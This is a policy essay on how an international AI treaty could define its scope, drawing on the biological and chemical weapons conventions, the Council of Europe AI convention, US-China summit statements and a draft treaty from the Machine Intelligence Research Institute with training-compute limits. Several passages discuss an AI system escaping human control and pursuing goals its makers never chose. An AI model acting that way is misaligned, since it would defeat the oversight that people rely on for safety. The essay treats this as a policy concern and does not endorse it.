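# How an AI treaty could define the systems it covers: lessons from toxins, bioregulators and incapacitants

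## What a scope clause decides, and where AI agreements stand

A scope clause sets what an international agreement covers, such as which weapons a treaty bans or which waters and fish it regulates. An agreement on artificial intelligence would need one too, but the clause is hard to write because much the same techniques run a spam filter and a program that finds security holes in a bank's software, and governments have not agreed where between the two the danger begins.

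A scope clause can cover too little, leaving something as harmful as the banned thing legal, or too much, restricting people who are doing nothing wrong. Chlorine shows both risks. On 22 April 1915 the German army released almost 150 tons of it near Ypres, in Belgium. Chlorine was an industrial chemical then and still is, as the political scientist Alexander Kelle pointed out in UNIDIR's *Science, technology and the CBW regimes*, a 2005 journal issue from the UN's disarmament research institute. A treaty that banned chlorine outright would close water treatment plants, while one that ignored it would permit another attack like the one at Ypres.

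A scope clause that covers too little exposes people to harm from what it leaves out, while one that covers too much burdens industry and researchers. Covering too much also weakens the treaty over time, because governments stop enforcing rules that catch mostly harmless things. An AI agreement runs the same two risks. It would miss a smaller, cleverly trained model if it covered only very large ones, and it would subject a hospital's scheduling software to treaty inspection if it covered every program that learns from data.

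### The two weapons conventions

States have worked on this problem for half a century under two treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins for hostile purposes, and to destroy any such weapons they hold. A toxin is a poison of natural origin, or a synthetic copy of one. The BWC has no inspectors. Its parties exchange yearly declarations that the treaty does not require, and a state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where five members hold vetoes. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

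The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and requires parties to destroy their stocks and the plants that made them. States declare certain chemicals and factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, visit them to check compliance. By July 2023, the United States had destroyed the last declared stockpile.

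Both treaties rest on a general purpose criterion, a rule that bans every agent of a broad kind unless its type and quantity fit a permitted purpose. The CWC adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that are subject to declaration and inspection. In effect, the CWC has two scopes, a very wide one for what it forbids and a much narrower one for what inspectors routinely check. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules. Using it as a weapon still breaks the treaty, but chlorine producers do not have to declare their output under it. The BWC has a wide ban but no comparable lists of agents subject to declaration and inspection.

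### Agents between chemistry and biology

Specialists usually arrange chemical and biological agents on a spectrum. Mustard gas, a manufactured chemical, is at one end, and anthrax, a living bacterium that multiplies in its victim, is at the other. The agents in between share features of both, so the division that the names of the two treaties suggest is clean only at the extremes.

Incapacitants are nearest the chemical end. They are chemicals meant to disable people by acting on the central nervous system, and official texts call them "CNS-acting chemicals". The best-known case is the fentanyl-type gas that killed more than 120 hostages when Russian forces pumped it into a Moscow theatre in October 2002 to end a siege. Next come bioregulators, chemicals that the body makes to control its own functions and that do harm in the wrong amount. For example, the pancreas releases insulin to lower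 blood sugar, and diabetics inject it to stay alive, but an overdose can kill. Toxins come after that. Ricin comes from a living thing, the castor bean, but behaves like a chemical because it is not alive and does not spread from person to person.

Some agents fall under both treaties. Ricin is a toxin under the BWC and is also on the CWC's first schedule. Robin Coupland, then a medical adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, predicted in the same UNIDIR issue that some new weapons "would fulfil the definitions of both biological and chemical agents" in the two conventions. Coupland also objected to calling incapacitating chemicals "non-lethal". How many victims die depends on the dose and on how vulnerable the victims are, so a drafter who sorts agents by lethality is sorting them by the circumstances of an attack, not by a property of the substance.

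That last point largely carries over to AI, since the harm a model can do depends heavily on who runs it and with what tools. Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Ricin is the same molecule in every laboratory and a chemist can test for it, whereas developers keep changing an AI model after its release, and anyone with a copy can change it further. The politics also differ. The United States had renounced biological weapons before it signed the BWC, while the governments that would have to sign a strict AI treaty are now competing to build what it would restrict.

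### Training, models, systems and FLOP

Four technical terms appear in nearly every proposed AI rule. An AI *model* is a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, that determine its output for a given input. Engineers set the weights by *training*: a computer runs the model on huge amounts of text, images or other data, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *Post-training* is further training, after the first large round, that turns a model that only predicts text into one that follows instructions.

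An AI *system* is a model together with the software, tools and other models around it. ChatGPT is a system, and the GPT models that OpenAI trains are one part of it. The distinction matters to a drafter because the same model can be used in a homework helper and in an agent with access to a company's servers. Rules that apply to systems, unlike rules that apply to models, can treat these two uses differently, but regulators would have to keep track of many more systems than models.

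*FLOP* stands for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The number of FLOP used to train a model is a rough measure of how much computation the training took. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) FLOP per second. A thousand H100s at full speed would therefore perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, though it would take longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of the hardware. Most AI rules that set a numerical threshold use total FLOP instead.

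### AI agreements in December 2026

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. One treaty about AI has been opened for signature, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), which is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

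Under Article 2 of the convention, an AI system is one that runs on a machine, serves some goal, stated or unstated, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs, such as forecasts, text, advice or decisions, must be able to affect the physical world or a virtual one. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the wording comes from a definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, adopted in November 2023, and the word "infers" distinguishes AI from simpler software that only carries out rules people have written. The definition therefore covers every large language model and a spam filter that learned from examples, but not a tax calculator with fixed rules. The drafters wanted a text abstract enough to survive changes in the technology, and they stated that it was not meant to have universal meaning.

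Because a definition that wide excludes few systems, Article 3 limits the convention to activities in the life of an AI system, from design to retirement, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention applies in full to public authorities. Its scope for private companies varies by party, even though the definition is the same, because each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database reproduces three such declarations in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the principles to private companies, the EU will do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures.

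The duties are loose as well. Parties must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, and the explanatory report accepts that existing law can meet this requirement. The convention's broad scope is probably the reason, since few governments would accept strict obligations for everything from spam filters to frontier models. The convention also leaves out national defence, lets parties exempt national security, and largely leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use. A company could train a new frontier model and test it in-house without coming under the convention, unless the tests could interfere with the rights the convention protects.

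The convention is also not yet in force. That requires five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have signed, but China has not. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and in October the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no other ratification. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council, the convention needs at least four more ratifications, three of them from member states. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027 because of the waiting period.

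The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, have so far held talks without publishing a text. In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* describes little follow-up to that step until the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump said the two sides had discussed working together on guardrails. Asked which ones, he answered "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

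A second summit, in Washington in September, set up a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders would now use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). At the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" but did not go into a definition of superintelligence, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) from BigGo Finance, a market news site. The same day, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as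 Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The most specific result of Shenzhen concerns weapons, and it shows how much depends on scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the next day, in remarks that Reuters reported and that appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said both that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". These are two different rules. Under the first, a human would have a part in choosing a supply route if an AI system planned it. Under the second, a drone could fire on a single truck with no human involved, provided nobody counted that as major. "Involved" is open as well, since it could mean giving the order or merely having the chance to stop it. Neither government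 has explained how the understanding will work, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days after the summit. (Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, in a separate process.)

The Trump administration uses "SI" simply as a new name for AI. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which does not yet exist. A promise about superintelligence would cover thousands of military systems under the administration's definition and possibly none under the researchers'. A fourth summit is due in mid-December, at the G20 meeting in Miami.

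The texts that would limit frontier AI come from outside government. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft treaty with commentary. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has warned for many years that advanced AI could escape human control. They believe that developers are not on track to make superintelligent AI safe before someone builds it, and that the likely result is human extinction. Their draft would therefore halt progress towards it, for decades if necessary, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

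The halt is defined mainly by numerical thresholds. The draft prohibits any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs need neither. Scher and colleagues estimate that two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, each took four to five times the upper limit to train, so the limit is below what companies had already done by 2025. Existing models could stay in use. The draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which helps explain why the cap is so low. A third restriction covers research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. This restriction can't be reduced to a number, so someone has to judge what a piece of research leads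 to.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They also concede that nobody knows at what scale of training the danger begins, so they set the limits low. No government has taken up the text. Its drafters are advocates who accept large sacrifices because they think the alternative is far worse, and a negotiated treaty would surely be looser. But its clauses contain definitions and figures that can be tested against cases, unlike a phrase such as "minimum guardrails".

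### The parts of a scope clause

Set side by side, the weapons conventions, the Council of Europe's treaty and the Scher draft divide up the work of a scope clause in much the same way. Its parts are:

- a purpose test, which sorts things by what people intend to do with them, as the general purpose criterion does;
- a list of named items, such as the CWC's schedules;
- a numerical threshold, which for AI usually means an amount of training computation;
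- a unit of regulation, meaning the thing to which the rules attach and which inspectors would count, whether a model, a training run or a developer;
- a test of capability or function, which looks at what a system can do or at the job it performs;
- exemptions, for example for defence, research or policing;
- an overlap rule, for cases that fall under two regimes at once;
- a procedure for settling borderline cases and for moving the boundary when the technology changes.

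## Defining by purpose

The general purpose criterion prohibits substances according to what the holder wants them for, rather than by name. It is older than both the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Diplomats first set it out in full in a draft treaty for the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons. That conference failed, but the idea survived because it suits substances like chlorine, which a treaty can neither ban outright nor ignore.

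### How the test works

Under Article I of the BWC, states may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes. The article doesn't list specific germs or toxins. A vaccine maker may grow a dangerous bacterium if the vaccine requires it, but only in amounts that the vaccine work justifies. Article I also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

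The CWC builds the same idea into its definition of a chemical weapon. Applying Article II, in the text that the OPCW publishes, takes three steps:

1. *Toxicity.* A chemical is toxic if its action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The ingredients for making it, called precursors, count as well.
2. *Purpose.* The holder must intend the chemical for a permitted purpose. These are peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not rely on poisoning as a method of warfare, such as burning a toxic rocket fuel; and law enforcement, which has caused disputes of its own.
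3. *Consistency.* The type and quantity of the chemical must fit that purpose.

A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if it is not intended for a permitted purpose, or if its type or quantity is inconsistent with that purpose, even if it is stored in a drum and nobody has built a shell for it. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the convention defines the permitted purposes but not "chemical weapons purposes". A purpose that nobody thought of in the 1990s is therefore forbidden unless it fits one of the permitted categories. If the drafters had listed the forbidden purposes instead, a new one would have been legal.

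Ricin can pass or fail depending on who holds it:

| Step | Ricin for cancer research | Ricin for an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Ricin can kill, so it is a toxic chemical | Same molecule, same answer |
| Purpose | Medical research is a permitted purpose | Poisoning people is not |
| Consistency | A small stock fits laboratory work; a large one would not | There is no permitted purpose for any quantity to fit |
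| Result | Lawful, subject to the strict rules for scheduled chemicals | A chemical weapon, even as powder in a jar |

Syria has used the medical explanation to defend its production of ricin. It joined the CWC in 2013, under international pressure after a nerve agent attack on its population that August. *Lost in the Gap* (Crowley and Dando, 2023) describes what followed. Syria's first declaration contained too little about toxins, and the United States and other parties questioned it. In 2014 Syria amended the declaration to list a ricin plant, Al-Maliha, as a chemical weapons production facility. But it maintained that the ricin had been for medical purposes such as cancer research, and that it had disposed of the whole stock before the treaty took effect for Syria.

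These statements are hard to reconcile. The treaty's definition of a weapons production facility excludes the single small plant that a state may run to make the most tightly controlled chemicals for permitted purposes. Crowley and Dando ask why, if the work was medical, Syria did not prove it and carry on. The OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's plant by July 2018. The ricin was already gone when Syria joined the treaty, so inspectors could not check whether the quantity matched Syria's account.

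### Agents that did not exist when the text was written

The definition of a toxic chemical rests on effects, so it includes chemicals that were unknown in 1993. It covers all such chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", and the BWC has nearly the same phrase for toxins. The ban therefore applies equally to a toxin made by a plant, by an engineered bacterium or by a chemist using no organism.

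Neither convention mentions bioregulators, but the criterion covers them too. Insulin can kill in a large enough dose, which makes it a toxic chemical under Article II. A pharmacist's supply is lawful because its purpose is medical and the amount is consistent with that purpose. The same vials are chemical weapons if the person holding them intends to poison people with them. If chemists invent an altered bioregulator in 2030, with effects no natural one has, the same three steps will apply and no state will need to amend the treaty. The CWC does not mention CNS-acting chemicals either, and the OPCW applies the criterion to any of them that meet the definition of a toxic chemical.

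The schedules, by contrast, contain only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. In 2023 a working group of the OPCW's scientific advisers identified nine toxins as most relevant to investigations of alleged use. Seven of them, including botulinum toxin, were on no schedule, yet the ban on using them as weapons had applied since 1997. In *Toxin and bioregulator weapons*, a submission to that year's CWC review conference, Crowley and Dando (2023) cite the working group and urge states to reaffirm the criterion as the safeguard that keeps the ban up to date.

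The drawback of this breadth is that the toxicity step excludes very little, since most medicines, and even table salt, can kill at some dose. Whether a chemical is covered therefore depends almost entirely on its purpose.

### Intent and defence research

Inspectors can weigh a drum and analyse its contents, but they have to infer the owner's purpose. This is hardest for defence research on toxins, because a scientist who wants to protect soldiers from a poisonous aerosol needs much of the same knowledge as one who wants to make it.

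Crowley and Dando reviewed published papers and other open sources on this kind of work in several countries. In the United States, for instance, military and military-related researchers engineered non-toxic forms of botulinum toxin and worked with aerosolised ricin. Much of the published work had an evident medical or protective purpose. Crowley and Dando point to particular concern about the National Biological Threat Characterization Center, which the United States established in 2004. Its planned activities included work on bioregulators, new ways of delivering agents and "red teaming", meaning the duplication of threat scenarios. The United States also appears to read the BWC as allowing the development of biological weapons for "threat assessment", which Crowley and Dando call questionable. They conclude that outsiders cannot determine the purpose of all this research, even though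 the United States is far more open than many countries.

The Indian papers are stranger because the scientists' stated purpose was to develop a weapon. In 2018 researchers from India's Defence Research and Development Organisation and related bodies argued that, since the BWC had banned most germ weapons, scientists needed to look for new agents in stinging plants. They wanted a "future bio-weapon for self-defence purposes". But a plant poison is a toxin, so the BWC also covers it. The treaty's exception for protective purposes fits vaccines and masks far better than a weapon that a state keeps for its own defence. The papers suggest that some scientists misunderstood the treaty or had never read it, but they don't show that India built anything.

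In China, scientists at military medical institutions take part in a national brain research programme. Some of the work is on bioregulators, such as serotonin and orexin, in flies, fish and mice, and some is on thinking and behaviour in monkeys. The declared aims are benign, and the research could clearly help to treat brain disorders. Crowley and Dando worry that the same findings could help somebody design a weapon that alters how people think.

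None of this proves a violation, though the Indian authors may think it does. The method is also biased, because a search of open publications finds most in the countries that publish most and is unlikely to find a well-hidden programme. Accusing countries is awkward too. In their submission to the review conference, a month after the article, Crowley and Dando replaced the countries' names with "a State in the Americas" and "an Asian State".

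Both treaties permit protective work, and they have to, because nobody can be confident in a mask, a detector or an antidote without studying the poison it is supposed to stop, which often means handling it. A treaty that prohibited such research would leave its members defenceless against a state that stayed outside or cheated. Crowley and Dando accept this but object to the secrecy. CWC parties must report on their protective programmes every year, while the BWC's yearly declarations only encourage such reports. In both cases, the public learns too little to judge what the work is for.

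They also want CWC parties to agree guidelines on "types and quantities", the part of the criterion that inspectors can most easily check. Guidelines would help more with some agents than others. A large stock of chlorine is weak evidence of a weapons programme, since industry uses so much of it. With a very potent toxin, a stock large enough to alarm neighbouring states may be no larger than one a laboratory could justify. Research may produce results without producing any stock to check.

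States have accused each other on these grounds for decades. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how such agreements might end, collects examples under the BWC. The United States has accused Russia and North Korea, and Russia has accused the United States over biological laboratories. The study also cites Boris Yeltsin's admission, as president of Russia, that Moscow had broken the treaty. Moscow was one of the three capitals that opened the treaty for signature and kept its official documents, so a state can sponsor a purpose-based ban and still break it. No party has formally withdrawn from the BWC.

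### The criterion in national law

The purpose criterion in a treaty binds governments, but the people who make weapons are officials, scientists, company staff or terrorists. Meselson and Robinson, in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, propose dealing with these weapons under international criminal law because the BWC and CWC address individual responsibility only to a limited degree. The conventions otherwise depend on each government to pass its own laws. Article IV of the BWC obliges parties to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on their territory, and Article VII of the CWC obliges them to back the prohibitions with criminal penalties.

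A government can pass such a law and still leave out the purpose criterion. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, warned that national laws must cover toxic chemicals that are on no schedule. If a parliament copies only the schedules into its criminal code, someone who prepares an attack with an unlisted poison commits no offence under that code, although the state is still bound to stop the attack. Sims also wanted the laws to cover everyone, including the government's own scientists, soldiers and ministers. In Britain this issue came up in a public consultation in 1995, and campaigners won Section 37 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which applies the act to people in public service as it does to everyone else. Australia and Canada already had similar provisions. Such clauses matter a great deal for defence research, where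 most people who handle toxins work for the state.

By early 2003, nearly six years after the CWC came into force, only 42 parties (28%) had legislation covering all the key areas. Coverage has since improved. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts 130 of 193 parties with laws covering every measure on its minimum list, 36 with laws covering some of them and 27 that have reported none. The OPCW changed its criteria in 2013, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

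Two of the OPCW's other counts bear more directly on the purpose test. By July 2025, 143 parties had reported a full definition of "toxic chemicals" in their law, and 139 a full definition of "purposes not prohibited", up from 96 in 2013. So 54 parties had not reported writing the second half of the test fully into law. Some of them may not need to, because in certain countries the treaty's definitions apply domestically without being copied into statute. But the figures may also overstate how widely the test is applied, because they rely on governments' own reports and count only laws. A country could be included in both counts even if its police and customs officers never looked beyond the scheduled chemicals.

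### The Scher draft's presumption of aim

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive performance is so far above human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The CWC also defines a toxic chemical by what it can do to a body, but then adds a test of purpose. The draft treaty has no such test because Scher and colleagues think nobody can safely build such a system at present, whatever its purpose.

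Their definition is nearly impossible to apply directly. No regulator could safely test whether a finished system can destroy humanity. Judging a system before training is no easier because, as Scher and colleagues concede, nobody can confidently predict a new AI's capabilities until it has been trained. They would have preferred to limit capability but settled for limiting computation as a stand-in.

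A sub-clause of Article II connects the two. AI development that exceeds the draft's training limits without explicit authorisation from the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement, "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, contains the same presumption but gives the agency a different name.

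Suppose a company starts a training run above the limit without permission. Under a CWC-style test, its accusers would need evidence of its purpose, such as internal plans or a witness, and the company would reply that it was only trying to build a better coding assistant. Under the presumption, inspectors would need to establish only the size of the run and the lack of a permit. The company's reply would make no difference, because the sub-clause provides no way to rebut the presumption. The company could use the draft's dispute procedure, but under the definition it could contest only those two facts.

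The run would be illegal anyway, under the article that sets the limits. The presumption makes the offence more serious by turning a breach of a technical limit into a breach of the central promise in Article I, never to develop or seek to develop superintelligence. The draft's enforcement measures begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could end with other states acting to disrupt the project.

Purpose matters again at the permit stage, where the agency may approve particular kinds of work, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and let them exceed the limit under its oversight. The United States and China could each veto such a permit. For runs that need approval, developers would have to hand over all their training code and data beforehand, so an official could compare the stated purpose with what the developer was about to do. BWC parties have no comparable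 right to inspect each other's laboratories.

Some CWC provisions also use physical facts as evidence of purpose. The definition of a chemical weapons production facility covers equipment for making any chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. An inspector does not need to establish the owners' intent. The inference is strong because an honest company has no reason to build such a plant on that scale.

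For AI the inference is much weaker. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the draft's main training limit by mid-2025, and many of the developers just wanted to sell chatbots. Some leading laboratories do say they are aiming at superintelligence, but the presumption would still often be false. The draft doesn't really need it to be true, since its drafters object to the risk whatever the motive. They could get nearly the same effect more plainly by deleting the word "aim" and making unauthorised training above the limit a breach of Article I in itself. The presumption also doesn't cover dangerous projects that stay below the limits, so for those the draft has to rely on its restrictions on research.

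### Dangerous systems with peaceful purposes

The CWC's criterion works because a chemical becomes a weapon only when somebody intends to use it as one. An AI system may be dangerous even if nobody intends harm. Scher and colleagues are most concerned about a system that escapes human control and pursues goals its makers never chose. If those makers had wanted to cure cancer, they would pass the CWC's three steps, because medical research is a permitted purpose.

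The protocol on blinding laser weapons, which outlawed a weapon in advance, prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness in combat. Scher and colleagues note that such wording does not stop anyone from making the banned item by accident, so their Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence.

The weapons conventions have the same gap, though it has mattered less. A state does not break the BWC merely because a virus escapes from a vaccine laboratory, since its purpose was peaceful and safety rules cover the prevention of leaks. The drafters of the BWC could leave accidents to other law because they were banning weapons. A treaty against loss of control over AI would be mostly about accidents, so a clause that excused peaceful purposes would excuse most of the conduct that worries its supporters.

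The analogy also fails because many AI models are general-purpose. A batch of ricin has an owner and usually an intended use, but a general-purpose model has many users with different purposes, most of which its developer may not know. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that such systems can help with several steps in making biological and chemical weapons, including troubleshooting laboratory errors, and that safeguards against this have improved but remain imperfect. The same model also helps pharmacists and students, so the result of applying the CWC's purpose step to it would vary from one conversation to the next.

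The consistency step works no better for quantity, because anyone with one copy of a model can make a thousand, so the number of copies is not evidence of purpose. The type of model is more promising. If a developer had trained a model further on weapons data and removed its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, it would be hard to claim that the model was meant to help with homework. A drafter could use such evidence, but it would catch only models deliberately adapted for harm.

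### Banning uses

The case for a purpose test in AI is strongest for bans on particular uses, where a person or government has an identifiable intention. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that AI rules based on computing power miss weaponised systems and burden harmless ones. It recommends regulating systems by "their intended use and foreseeable effects", as the law of armed conflict does, and points to the legal reviews that states must carry out before they adopt a new weapon. This approach would cover a small model that picks targets for a missile but not an enormous model that translates novels. It would also still apply if engineers changed how they build AI, much as the CWC applies to new poisons.

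Adding "foreseeable effects" improves on a definition based on intent alone, since a developer could not escape by pleading good motives if the harm was predictable. But people disagree most about which effects are foreseeable. Scher and colleagues think human extinction is the foreseeable effect of current AI development, and the companies developing AI plainly don't. The precedent for defining by purpose is also less clear than it looks. The CWC does define weapons by purpose, but its routine inspections depend on lists of specific chemicals, and states review the legality of their own new weapons.

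For some of the worst uses, a purpose test already applies. A toxin that an attacker makes with a chatbot's help is as illegal as one made from a textbook, because both conventions cover toxins however they are made. An AI agreement would add more where no ban exists yet. The understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen, on keeping humans involved in military decisions, is a rule about use, so it would apply to small models as well as large ones.

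The first argument against defining systems by purpose is that a ban on uses takes effect after the model exists, when copies may already be on thousands of computers. Scher and colleagues judge that nobody can feasibly stop people from using the many models whose weights are already public. That is tolerable if the worst result is a crime that the police can investigate afterwards, but not if a single failure could be catastrophic, so their draft tries to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them.

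Defensive work would be a difficulty here as well. A military that trains a model to break into foreign computer networks can say it needs the model to find weaknesses in its own, and that may well be true. An AI treaty would probably have to permit such work for the same reason that the BWC permits research on vaccines. Its inspectors would then face the question that Crowley and Dando could not answer about the toxin laboratories, but with no stock to weigh. If the treaty gave them access, they could look at the training data and the tasks developers had set the model.

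## Defining by list

A purpose test applies to everything, so it doesn't help inspectors decide which of the world's many thousands of chemical plants to visit. The CWC uses its three schedules for that.

### What puts a chemical on a schedule

Under the guidelines in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, states weigh how useful a chemical would be as a weapon against how much legitimate industry needs it.

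- *Schedule 1* is for chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, their close chemical relatives, and ingredients one step away from becoming such a weapon. A further factor is that the chemical has little or no peaceful use. Sarin and mustard gas are on it.
- *Schedule 2* is for chemicals that pose a significant risk, many of them precursors, and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities.
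- *Schedule 3* is for chemicals with a history or potential as weapons that industry may make in bulk. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that now goes into plastics, is an example.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's guidelines for its schedules list factors to consider, so a chemical can fit them without being on a schedule. Chlorine has been used as a weapon in war, like phosgene, which is scheduled, and industry makes far more of it. Yet chlorine is on none of the three schedules, presumably because so many plants produce and use it.

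Some entries cover whole families of chemicals. Sarin appears in the OPCW's list only as an example of its entry, which covers every chemical that joins a common core to any of a stated range of attachments. A variant of sarin within that range is therefore on Schedule 1 before anyone has made it. The schedules have fewer than fifty entries, but the 2024 edition of the *Handbook on Chemicals* contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals that states had declared by the end of 2023.

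### Duties and quantities

The strictest rules apply to Schedule 1 chemicals. According to the Verification Annex in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a country may use these chemicals only for research, medicine, drug-making or protection. It may hold no more than one tonne in total and acquire no more than one tonne a year. It may run one small plant to make them, which inspectors monitor with on-site instruments. Any other facility may make at most 10 kg a year. The country may export them only to another party to the convention, which may not pass them on to a third country, and both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer.

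For the rest of industry, duties begin at set quantities:

| Category | States declare a site above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, outside the single small plant | 100 g a year, or any amount for protective work | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2, toxic chemicals marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
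| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical at one plant |

The Schedule 2 figures include chemicals that a site processes or consumes, while the Schedule 3 figures count only production.

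The last two rows cover chemicals that are on no schedule. According to American regulations in the Federal Register (1999), the aim is to identify facilities capable of producing chemical weapons or their precursors. Inspection guidance from the UK government (2016) similarly cites the versatility of these plants. The rule concerns equipment that could be used to make something else, regardless of what it makes now.

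Inspections get lighter as the categories get wider. A Schedule 2 inspection may last 96 hours, with 48 hours' notice. Inspections of Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants may last only 24 hours and require 120 hours' notice, and the sites are chosen partly at random. These two categories share an annual cap for each country of three inspections plus 5% of its declared sites, or twenty if that is lower, so a country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight.

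### How the list comes to stand for the ban

The annex states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", so an unlisted poison can still be one. Listing a chemical can only add restrictions. For example, the general definition permits the use of toxic chemicals in industry and farming, but nobody may use a Schedule 1 chemical for those purposes.

Being unlisted does matter in one place, the definition of a riot control agent, which covers only unscheduled chemicals. A police force therefore cannot call a scheduled chemical tear gas.

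Officials easily confuse the treaty's lists with its definition of a chemical weapon. A question-and-answer sheet from India's National Authority CWC, the office that implements the treaty there, describes the first list as "Schedule-1 Chemicals (i.e. Chemical Weapons)". But a laboratory's licensed sample of ricin is on that list and is not a weapon, while an army's chlorine shells are weapons even though chlorine is not on the list. The shorthand probably did no harm in a sheet telling companies what to declare, but Sims warned legislators against using it in a criminal code.

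The mistake is understandable because so much of the daily work involves lists. A British laboratory needs a licence for a Schedule 1 chemical. Its staff can check in a minute whether a substance is on the schedule, but they can't look up its intended purpose.

The inspection rules also focus on listed chemicals. Under the treaty, the "particular aim" of inspecting Schedule 3 plants, and even plants that make only unscheduled chemicals, is to confirm the absence of Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors may take samples there to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. A plant making an unlisted toxin for a weapon would be breaking the treaty, but inspectors on a routine visit would not be looking for that toxin.

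This narrowness helps protect companies' trade secrets, so they are more willing to admit inspectors who are looking for particular substances than inspectors who may examine everything. A laboratory can also check a sample against a list of known chemicals far more easily than it can judge whether an unknown chemical is harmless.

### Two toxins on the list

Ricin and saxitoxin, the two toxins on Schedule 1, have little in common chemically. Ricin is a large protein and saxitoxin is a small molecule (OPCW, 2023). According to OPCW slides (2025), saxitoxin can kill in hours by causing paralysis, ricin can kill in days by stopping cells from making protein, and neither has an antidote.

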